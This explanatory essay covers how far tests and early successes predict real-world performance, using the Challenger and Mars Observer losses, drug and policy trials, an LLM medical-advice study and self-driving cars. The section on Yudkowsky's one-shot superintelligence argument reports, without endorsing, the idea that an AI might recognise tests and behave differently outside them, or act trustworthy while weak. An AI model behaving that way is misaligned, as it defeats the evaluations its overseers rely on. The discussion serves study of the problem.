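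The physicist Richard Feynman examined the reasoning behind that acceptance in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman called it a strange use of the term to claim a "safety factor" of three because the O-rings had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Engineers may build a bridge to hold three times its intended load, in case of unexpectedly heavy traffic or hidden flaws in the material. If the intended load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, so the erosion meant the designers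 had misunderstood something about the joint. Until they understood it, they could not rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

Officials did have a formula for predicting erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so a ring predicted to lose a third of its radius might lose two thirds for that reason alone. An equally large error in another input, such as the strength of the gas jet, would take the damage past a full radius. Gas had also leaked past rings without eating through them, so a ring could fail in a way that the formula did not cover.

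A near miss like this is slight evidence that the ring will hold again, since it held this time. But engineers trusted the joint mainly because they thought they understood it, and the erosion was strong evidence that they did not. Because the damage contradicted their prediction, the shuttle's flights deserved less weight than their number alone would justify, unlike the Wrights' short flights, which deserved extra weight because they matched a prediction.

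NASA relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines in a similar way. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After inspectors found cracks in the blades of the shuttle's fuel pumps, NASA began to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. It also limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the earliest point at which inspectors had found cracks. They had found none at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have formed at any time in between, and in later experiments some appeared at 1,150. Feynman accepted that inspecting the blades between flights might be enough if cracks always grew slowly, but he doubted that anyone knew that they did.

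He found a much better attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a customer would and treated any error as very serious, even though nobody had been in danger. This let the group learn from mistakes that would otherwise have looked like harmless near misses. It had found only about six such errors.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

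When Feynman asked how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew, working engineers estimated about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

For comparison, Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 4%. Many of the failures came on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

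A NASA safety analysis of February 1985 argued that such figures did not apply because the shuttle carried people, and so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The analysis also said that the history of crewed spaceflight justified using engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman replied that NASA was appealing to history while rejecting Ullian's count of what had happened, and that its engineers' judgment was a thousand times more pessimistic than the managers' figure.

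*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a later NASA paper, traces this reluctance to the Moon programme. Early estimates of the risk to Apollo were so high that NASA stopped producing them to avoid worrying the public. The paper argues that, as a result, the shuttle's designers made choices that a proper risk analysis would have discouraged.

Feynman's own estimate for the main engines shows how failures can be more informative than successes. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with about 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the repairs seemed to be working. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission needs about 500 seconds from each engine, which makes the risk from unknown faults about 1 in 500 per engine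 per mission. Management's figure for the engines was again 1 in 100,000.

### What 24 successful flights could show

Twenty-four flights without a loss give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate, by the method behind the rule of three. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights in a row without a loss to support the managers' figure from its flight record alone.

The shuttles made 135 flights before they retired in 2011. NASA lost a second crew in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, so the overall loss rate was about 1.5%. At that rate, there was about a 70% chance that all 24 flights through the end of 1985 would succeed, so the clean record did not require a safe shuttle or unusual luck.

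The early flights were probably more dangerous than the average flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in thirty years to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper's summary, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give Hamlin's estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. They also list earlier predictions, including Weatherwax's of 1 in 35. The last column below applies each estimate to the shuttle's first 24 flights.

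| Risk of loss per flight | Origin of the figure | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 68 | Two losses in 135 flights | 70% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax's prediction | 50% |
| 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | NASA's estimate in hindsight | 7% |

The 24 successes were only 1.27 times as likely under the managers' estimate of the risk as under the engineers'. The loss on the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. An observer initially undecided between the two estimates would have learned very little from nearly five years of successful flights, but a great deal from the loss 73 seconds into the next one.

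The 7% in the last row is low enough to raise doubt about the estimates made in hindsight. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. If the estimates are right, though, the chance of one loss or none was still about 25%, so they are not clearly wrong, and NASA may have been lucky until 1986.

The shuttle did not become safer with each safe flight. Hamlin found that its risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with the main causes. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, and more pieces of foam began to hit the shuttle. Despite the higher risk, the shuttle kept adding safe flights to its record for about four years,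 until *Columbia* broke up because foam had made a hole in its wing.

Benjamin and colleagues found that, for early uncrewed rockets, the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. Those rockets failed often, and engineers removed each cause once a failure revealed it.

John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said there had been "no way to know at the time" how high the real risk was. That is fair for the exact figure, but a detailed analysis could still have shown that the managers' figure was far too low. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even such an analysis, done just before *Challenger*, would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because it would have missed or underrated the causes of both accidents. With a true risk of 1 in 10, it would have given about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure.

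### Normalization of deviance

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote a long study of the launch decision, rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Decisions that looked like calculated wrongdoing to outsiders had seemed normal to the people who made them.

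She called the process the normalization of deviance. A ring comes back with damage that the design does not allow for. Engineers study it, find reasons to think the joint can tolerate it, and fly again. When the next shuttle returns safely, they begin to regard that amount of damage as normal. If a later ring is slightly worse, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted. They therefore gradually accept more erosion without ever making a decision that seems reckless to them.

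The Rogers Commission put more blame on particular managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings. The commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* found that the people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its engineers still objected after its managers changed their minds.

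Vaughan's explanation fits the earlier flights well, since engineers accepted the damage too, but it fits the night before *Challenger*'s last launch less well, because engineers did object then. If a few managers had hidden a danger they recognised, NASA could have removed much of the problem by replacing them, whereas if conscientious people had reasoned their way into accepting it, their successors might do the same with another part. The loss of *Columbia* supports Vaughan on this point, because foam had been hitting shuttles for years and they had kept returning safely.

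But she and Feynman were partly answering different questions. She was describing what people at NASA believed, which could be sincere without making a flight any safer, while he was describing how much a safe return should have reassured them.

### Mars Observer

NASA could inspect a shuttle's boosters after each flight and change the design before the next, but it could not do this with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that it launched on 25 September 1992. Controllers lost contact on 21 August 1993, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars, and never regained it.

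JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that Mars Observer turned off its transmitter before pressurising its fuel tanks, to protect the transmitter's tubes from the shock. It therefore sent no data at the moment of failure, and the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had to narrow down about 60 possible failures by elimination. The Board concluded that the most probable failure began with oxidiser slowly leaking through check valves, which should let fluid through in only one direction, during the eleven-month journey. In this scenario, the oxidiser met the fuel inside the tubing when the tanks were pressurised, and the reaction burst the tubing.

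According to Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer*, the escaping fuel and gas would probably have set the spacecraft spinning. It would then have entered an emergency mode that cancelled its stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on. The Board found no conclusive proof of any of this and could not rule out three other causes, such as a short circuit.

Mars Observer's designers adapted it from commercially produced satellites. The Board thought that NASA had relied too heavily on the record of those satellites, whose missions were fundamentally different. They had not stored fuel through a journey to another planet. The Board found no direct link between this reliance and the loss of the spacecraft.

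NASA had planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the spacecraft neared Mars, so valves intended for five days near Earth had to hold for eleven months in deep space. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they decided to wait because somebody had reminded the team that a similar system on the Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s had leaked after early pressurisation. If the Board was right about the cause, the team avoided a known problem by creating a condition that nobody had tested.

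### Systems that get only one critical attempt

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer as a main example in his essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that such a system could kill everyone, argues that people would have only one real attempt at building it safely, and that successes with weaker systems do not remove this difficulty.

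He points out that NASA had experience of earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, could test parts on the ground, and spent years planning. All this helped, and he thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without it. But the tests did not reproduce eleven months of leakage in space, and the spacecraft still failed. (He places the explosion at an engine restart, whereas the Board placed the failure earlier, during pressurisation. His argument does not depend on this.)

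Engineers can repair a spacecraft remotely only while they can communicate with it. In November 1982, engineers radioed the Viking 1 lander a software update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could no longer reach the lander to correct the mistake.

Some people object that a large project includes many smaller attempts, most of which can go wrong without disaster. Yudkowsky answers that the project as a whole can still be a single attempt. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. French soldiers could lose one fight and win another, but when the German army came through the Ardennes forest in 1940, France fell too quickly to rebuild its defences and start again.

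Yudkowsky then applies this to AI, where researchers can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if the experiment went wrong. They must use the results to predict how a system will behave once it could kill everyone. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Even a dishonest borrower has good reason to repay the ten. Yudkowsky thinks the step to superintelligence is much larger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, partly because researchers understand the inner workings of AI systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

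### How much earlier systems can teach

Several AI researchers and other readers replied beneath the essay. One agreed that there will be critical attempts, but argued that their chance of success depends heavily on work with weaker systems. People can use those systems to study the problem, strengthen defences and help with the research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the later ones. He considered this a disagreement about quantities, which the essay does not settle. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that people can learn from earlier systems, but doubts that they can learn enough.

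Another reader pointed out that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit meets conditions that no earlier rocket has met. A capsule built exactly like ten that have already carried astronauts to a space station and back is barely new, although a failure would still be fatal. Engineers can therefore make a critical attempt less new by testing in realistic conditions beforehand, or less critical by adding safeguards that limit the damage.

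In rocketry, lessons from one design did carry over to the next. Benjamin and colleagues report that the American Thor rocket failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers replaced its unreliable parts when they developed its successor, Delta, and by Delta's first flight they had removed most of the unexpected risks that had caused Thor's early failures. But they learned these lessons by losing rockets, whereas Yudkowsky argues that the failures that would teach researchers most about superintelligence are ones nobody would survive.

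His examples also do not show how often single attempts fail. One commenter noted that Germany, too, had only one attempt in 1940, and succeeded. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the update that ended its mission. A former aerospace engineer estimated that until about 2009, around half of CubeSats, small satellites made from standard parts, never made contact or fell silent within days. He said the failure rate later dropped to about 20%, mostly because companies reused designs and components. A new CubeSat's builders can therefore estimate their chances from many similar first attempts, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

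Good odds on each attempt may not be enough if there are several. The commenter who described "first" as a matter of degree expects a series of critical attempts, as each generation of AI helps to build the next. He guessed that people might succeed at one about two times in three. At those odds, the chance of succeeding at two in a row is about 44% if the attempts are independent.

He also identified a difference from spacecraft that supports Yudkowsky's position. A valve cannot recognise that it is being tested, but an AI system might, and it might behave differently outside the test. If so, even a long run of good test results would be weak evidence about its behaviour in use.

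One commenter suggested investigating the size of the gap by asking how much safety researchers at AI companies learn from one model about the next. If results on each generation predicted the behaviour of the following one well, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism. He could still object that none of those generations had been able to take control, so the record would not include the step that worries him. His critics could answer that he needs a reason to expect that step to be so different from the others, and that the loss of a Mars probe does not provide one.

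## Medicines and social programmes: from working in a trial to working in use

Doctors can give a drug to a thousand people and count how many get better, so a large trial avoids the shortage of attempts that made the shuttle's record so uninformative. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not, so that the two groups differ only by chance at the start. If the groups differ a great deal at the end, the treatment is very probably the reason. But patients who use the treatment later may differ from those in the trial, and so may their circumstances.

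### Three questions about a treatment

Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with separating three questions about treatments. "Can it work?" is about efficacy, the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances. "Does it work in practice?" is about effectiveness, the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of health care. "Is it worth it?" is about efficiency, the effect of a treatment in relation to the resources it uses. According to *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy Practice*, Cochrane himself said "effectiveness" where others said "efficacy", a word he disliked.

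Showing that a medicine or social programme can work takes more evidence than showing that a prototype aircraft can. One patient's recovery is not enough, because patients often recover without treatment. A trial that shows efficacy has measured an average effect over many people, though only in favourable conditions.

Haynes wrote that almost all clinical trials assess efficacy. They typically select patients who have been carefully diagnosed, are at high risk of getting worse, have no other serious illness, and are likely to follow the treatment and respond to it. These choices are sensible for detecting an effect, because a patient who never takes the tablets provides no information about what the tablets do. But the patients a doctor sees in ordinary practice may have several illnesses and forget to take their tablets.

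### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967), the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch argued that researchers often started trials without deciding what they wanted to know. They called a trial explanatory if it tests an idea about how a treatment acts, and pragmatic if it helps doctors choose between treatments. *Making trials matter* pairs explanatory trials with efficacy and pragmatic ones with effectiveness.

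James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells their main example. Doctors want to know whether 30 days of chemotherapy make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the patients who get radiotherapy alone must also wait until day 31 to start it, so that the chemotherapy is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, they start radiotherapy at once, as they would in a hospital.

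The two trials can favour opposite treatments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that immediate radiotherapy controls 60% of tumours, that delaying it by a month reduces this to 45%, and that chemotherapy during the delay raises it to 55%. Chemotherapy then improves control by ten percentage points in the explanatory trial (55% against 45%) but lowers it by five in the pragmatic trial (55% against 60%). Both results are correct, but a doctor who read only the explanatory trial would choose the worse treatment.

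Schwartz and Lellouch also disagreed with common practice about patients who drop out. In an explanatory trial, a researcher may want to exclude them because they did not receive the treatment under study. A pragmatic trial has to count them, because patients outside the trial will drop out too. Regulators came to insist on counting everyone after a trial of the heart drug Anturane. Its investigators had left some patients out of the results, and when a statistician put them back, the drug's apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant. Researchers now usually count everyone they assigned to a treatment, even in explanatory trials. This prevents them from excluding awkward cases, but the result still depends on how many people gave up during the trial, which may be far fewer than give up elsewhere.

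### A weight-loss drug in a trial and in ordinary care

Semaglutide, a weekly injection, shows how large that difference can be. In *Once-weekly semaglutide in adults with overweight or obesity*, Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2021) gave 2.4 milligrams a week to about two thirds of 1,961 adults and a placebo to the rest, and helped both groups change their habits. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight and the placebo group 2.4%. The main analysis included people who had stopped the injections.

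Cleveland Clinic (2025) followed 7,881 of its patients who had started semaglutide or a similar drug, tirzepatide. After a year, they had lost an average of 8.7% of their body weight, according to Patient Care Online's *High Discontinuation Rates of GLP-1 RA-Based Drugs Linked to Weight Loss*. More than half had stopped the injections by then. In the trial, only 17.1% of the semaglutide group stopped, according to Patient Care Online's *Real World Weight Loss With GLP-1s Falls Short of Trial Results*. More than 80% of the clinic's patients were also on low doses, which for semaglutide meant less than half the trial dose.

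Patients who stopped treatment within three months lost 3.6% of their body weight, those who stopped later in the year lost 6.8%, and those who continued lost 11.9%. Those who continued on a high dose of semaglutide lost 13.7%, close to the trial's result, so the drug itself seems to act much as it did in the trial. These figures probably overstate how much stopping reduced weight loss, because people who are losing little weight have more reason to stop. The overall comparison with the trial is also rough, because the clinic's average includes a second drug, covers a shorter period, and has no placebo group.

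A much larger study, *Post-Initiation Care Patterns and Weight Loss With Semaglutide and Tirzepatide for Obesity* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows where patients drop out of treatment. It used the records of 743,153 American adults who started one of the two drugs in 2024. The table gives the share of semaglutide patients with a recorded weight loss of at least 5% after a year. Each row covers a narrower group than the one above it.

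| Semaglutide patients counted | Share who lost at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 25.6% |
| Those with a recorded weight at 12 months | 51.9% |
| Those who also still had a prescription | 66.1% |
| Those who were also on a full maintenance dose | 82.9% |
| Participants in the trial by Wilding and colleagues, at 68 weeks | 86.4% |

The patients in the fourth row did almost as well as those in the trial, but they were only 8.8% of the people who started. The first row is too pessimistic, because about half the patients had no recorded weight at 12 months and some of them must have lost weight. Even if all those with no recorded weight had lost 5%, the total would reach only about 76%. Counting every trial participant without a final weight as a failure lowers the trial's figure to about 80%. So the missing weights cannot explain the whole gap, though they make its size very uncertain.

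The most common reasons patients at Cleveland Clinic stopped taking the drugs included cost and insurance, side effects, and shortages. Cochrane's third question therefore affects the answer to his second. A drug does little for people who cannot afford to keep taking it. *Real-world titration, persistence & weight loss of semaglutide and tirzepatide* describes a specialist clinic whose patients had steady insurance cover and organised support. They stayed on the drugs longer than patients in earlier studies of ordinary care, and their weight loss came close to that in the trials.

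Not every treatment does worse outside ideal conditions. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* scored trials of short counselling for drinkers by how closely they resembled ordinary care, and found no significant link between the score and the effect on drinking. Most of the trials were fairly close to ordinary care, so the comparison might have missed a difference between ideal and ordinary conditions. Any difference could plausibly be small, because a short conversation is much easier to complete than a year of injections.

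### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

A health service deciding whether to pay for a new drug cannot wait for a record of its use in ordinary care, so it has to predict the result from trials done elsewhere. A government that wants to copy another country's school or food programme has to do the same. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) that people making such predictions confuse three claims: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish the first, but policymakers need to know whether the third is true.

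She explains the gap with an equation for the outcome $Y$ of each person in a study:

$$Y = a + bX + W.$$

Let $X$ be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for those who do not. For each person, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the amount by which the treatment changes that person's outcome, and $W$ stands for other causes that add to the outcome. Random assignment makes $a$, $b$ and $W$ the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the average of $b$ among the people in the study.

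The value of $b$ can vary for the same treatment because it depends on what Cartwright calls the support team, the other factors the treatment needs to have any effect. A struck match, for example, lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen in the room. Most treatments and policies also need supporting factors. If a trial finds a benefit, enough of its participants must have had them, but the trial does not usually identify these factors and cannot show that they exist anywhere else.

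The infection rate is an obvious supporting factor for school deworming. A study of 75 primary schools in Busia district, Kenya, found that treating children for intestinal worms was a cheap way to improve attendance. Advocates say the study contributed to programmes that had treated over 7 million children in 26 countries since 2009. But Busia had some of the highest infection rates in Kenya, and a tablet that kills worms does nothing directly for a child without any. If 90% of children in one district are infected and only 20% in another, and the tablets help only infected children, the average benefit in the second district will be about two ninths of that in the first. The trial's average alone would be badly misleading there, but someone who knows that the benefit depends on infection can measure the infection rate and adjust the prediction.

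People often try to solve the problem by asking whether the new population resembles the old one. Researchers who ran an American experiment that helped families move out of public housing warned against applying the results to families with different homes, surroundings or reasons for moving. Cartwright calls this list a potpourri. It leaves out the cities' location, for example, and nobody explains why the listed features matter and others do not. Software engineers have the same difficulty when they choose representative test cases.

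She also thinks copying the original population is the wrong aim. A trial's average result may combine large benefits for some people with harm to others. A government that knows which circumstances made the difference can concentrate on the people the policy will help, and may get better results than the trial did.

### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25, and those in the small classes learned more. In 1996, California began reducing classes in the first years of school from around 30 pupils to 20 across the state. Its evaluators found only inconclusive evidence that the change had improved pupils' results.

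Reducing classes from 30 to 20 takes 50% more teachers and classrooms. The proportional increase in Tennessee was similar, but the experiment there covered a limited number of schools and needed few extra teachers. California needed many thousands within a few years, so schools hired people who were not fully qualified and turned other rooms into classrooms. Competent teachers and suitable rooms are supporting factors for small classes, and the programme itself made both harder to find.

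A hypothetical example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose that a small class adds five points to a pupil's score if the teacher is well trained. In an experiment where every teacher is well trained, the average gain is five points. If only 60% of pupils in a statewide programme have such a teacher, and the others gain nothing, the average gain falls to three. But the other 40% may lose points, because they would otherwise have had a well-trained teacher in a larger class. If they lose 7.5 points each, the average gain is zero. In both cases, a small class with a well-trained teacher still adds five points, as it did in the experiment.

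California's result is also weaker evidence of failure than people sometimes suggest. Nearly all schools made the change within a few years, so evaluators had few large classes for comparison. The inconclusive result is compatible with a modest benefit. The Tennessee trial was still poor evidence for a large benefit, because it could not show what would happen when a whole state tried to hire teachers at once.

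### A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright's main example is a programme that began in rural parts of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, in districts with about 9 million people. It provided extra food for children, health care, and nutrition lessons for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed between half and three quarters of the fall to this programme and others like it in the same areas. As far as her account goes, the evaluation was not a randomised trial, but she does not dispute that the programme worked there.

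The World Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, according to an assessment by Save the Children UK, malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. The lessons had taught mothers and other carers there more about looking after children. So the project failed because this knowledge did not lead to good enough diets for the children.

One reason was that families often replaced the child's usual meal with the project's food and gave the usual meal to somebody else. If a child normally eats 800 calories a day and the project adds 300, the child should get 1,100. But if the family gives 300 calories of the child's normal food to a brother, the child still gets 800, even though the project delivered all the food it promised.

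The other reason was that the lessons often reached the wrong person. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping. In a sizeable minority of families, the mother lived with her mother-in-law, who was in charge of the household's women. So a mother could know what her child needed but be unable to decide what food to buy or who ate it.

Cartwright thinks the same general principle probably held in both places: children's nutrition improves when they get extra food and when the people who control their food know what is good for them. In Tamil Nadu, the project's food was extra food, and the mothers who attended the lessons controlled what their children ate. In Bangladesh, neither was reliably true. She does not treat this as a simple lack of supporting factors, because the planners had thought of those and provided food along with the lessons. A planner could therefore copy every visible part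 of the programme and still leave out what made it work.

This could have been discovered beforehand. The development economist Howard White, who described the "mother-in-law effect", noted that the idea came from reading anthropological literature. Another trial in India, however large, would not have revealed it.

### How far repeated trials help

Advocates of trials reply that researchers can repeat them in different places. If a programme succeeds in several very different countries, its success probably does not depend on anything peculiar to one of them. *Small Changes, Big Results For The World's Poor*, by Glennerster and Kremer, gives the example of telling families how much schooling raises earnings, which increased enrolment in both the Dominican Republic and Madagascar. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, whom Cartwright quotes, write more generally that anyone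 who analyses data for a living probably believes that differences between cases are limited enough for the past to be informative about the future.

This is a good reply to the claim that trials teach nothing about other places. Repeated trials also let researchers find supporting factors by comparing the sites where a programme worked with those where it did not. Glennerster and Kremer recommend providing information about earnings to raise enrolment where most families underestimate the benefits of school, but they do not claim it will work everywhere. That underestimate is the supporting factor, and a government can check for it with a survey.

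Repetition without such an explanation is less helpful. By Laplace's rule, five successes at five sites make the chance of success at a sixth about 86%, but only if the sixth is like a random draw from the same collection of places. Researchers seldom choose sites at random. For a first trial, they often look for a place and a partner organisation that give the programme its best chance. This is reasonable for testing an idea, but it makes the sites unusually favourable. Mexico's Progresa programme, which paid mothers whose children attended school and health checks, inspired similar programmes in about thirty countries. But its founder, Santiago Levy, said that such programmes would obviously fail in many of the places that wanted one, in some cases because those places lacked the clinics that families would have to visit.

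Pritchett, in *We Knew Fire Was Hot*, doubts that more trials will settle what improves learning, where estimates already vary between countries, periods and school subjects. Each new trial adds a precise estimate for one more setting without explaining the variation. *Context Matters for Size*, which compares class-size effects in Tennessee, Tel Aviv and Teso in Kenya, weighs good estimates from elsewhere against poorer local ones. If an imperfect local study is wrong by two points, and the true effect in Tennessee differs from the local one by five, the local study is the better guide to the local effect, even though the Tennessee estimate is correct for Tennessee.

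The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Cartwright accepts that trials are excellent at showing that a programme worked, and the advocates' best examples include a reason why the programme should work elsewhere. They disagree mainly about how to divide effort between running more trials and finding out why a programme worked. The Bangladesh project supports Cartwright's side, since a few weeks of reading might have been more useful than another successful trial. But where nobody can guess the supporting factors in advance, trials at contrasting sites may be the only way to find them.

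### Medical advice from language models

A medical chatbot also needs supporting factors, including a user who describes the right symptoms and understands the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised study of large language models (LLMs) with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants imagined being the patient, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

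Bean and colleagues also gave the full cases directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
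| In the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. Part of the early loss came from missing information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

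The later loss happened even though the right answer was on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct. Participants' choices among them were hardly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions in their final answers correct. A doctor reading the same conversation might have recognised the important suggestion, but these tools were meant for people without medical training.

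The gap was smaller for deciding what to do, because the models did less well on their own. They chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. People using the models did so in no more than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Tests without human users did not predict these results. The models usually passed on medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a score above 80% corresponded to a success rate below 20% among users. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did not do best on the same cases as people did. Developers of AI agents take a similar risk when they rely on laboratory benchmarks that leave out the user.

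The study's participants were reading about an invented illness for a small payment. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. The study ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models, so its percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether their users will do better. More medical knowledge could have added at most about five points to the 94.9%. A model that prompted users for missing symptoms and made its main recommendation hard to overlook could have recovered far more of the accuracy lost in use.

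## Self-driving cars: from demonstration drives to public service

Twenty-five years passed between the first drive across America in a self-driving car and the first public taxi service without drivers. On 23 July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan that steered itself, on a trip they called "No Hands Across America". By a team member's account in The Robot Report, the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The researchers still worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

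Later that year, a German team drove more than 1,600 km in a car that also controlled its own speed, reaching 180 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* explains that the team wanted statistics on performance. The car reportedly drove about 95% of the distance itself, but a person had to intervene every 9 km on average. If those interventions came at random, only about one 20-kilometre trip in nine would have needed no help.

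### What forecasters expected

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In 2004, no vehicle finished the desert course of about 142 miles, and the best covered about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. In 2007, six completed a course of about 60 miles through the streets of a closed air base, among other traffic. Anyone who accused the teams of the first-step fallacy in 2004 would have been wrong about the next race, though public service was still far off.

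In 2009, Google began its own project, which became the company Waymo. Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, rode through Palo Alto in one of its cars. In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled a perfect drive that made him think the technology was very close. But a car that makes a serious mistake on one trip in a hundred, far too often for a taxi, will still give 99% of its passengers a perfect ride.

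| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Pomerleau: fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years | Public driverless rides after 25 years, in Phoenix |
| 2008 | General Motors: driverless cars on the road around 2018 | It stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: available to ordinary people within five years | Eight years, in Phoenix |
| 2015 | Pomerleau: commercially available in five or ten years | Five years in Phoenix, and five cities after ten |
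| 2025 | Elon Musk: Tesla's service available to half the US population by the start of 2026 | Driverless rides in six cities by October 2026 |

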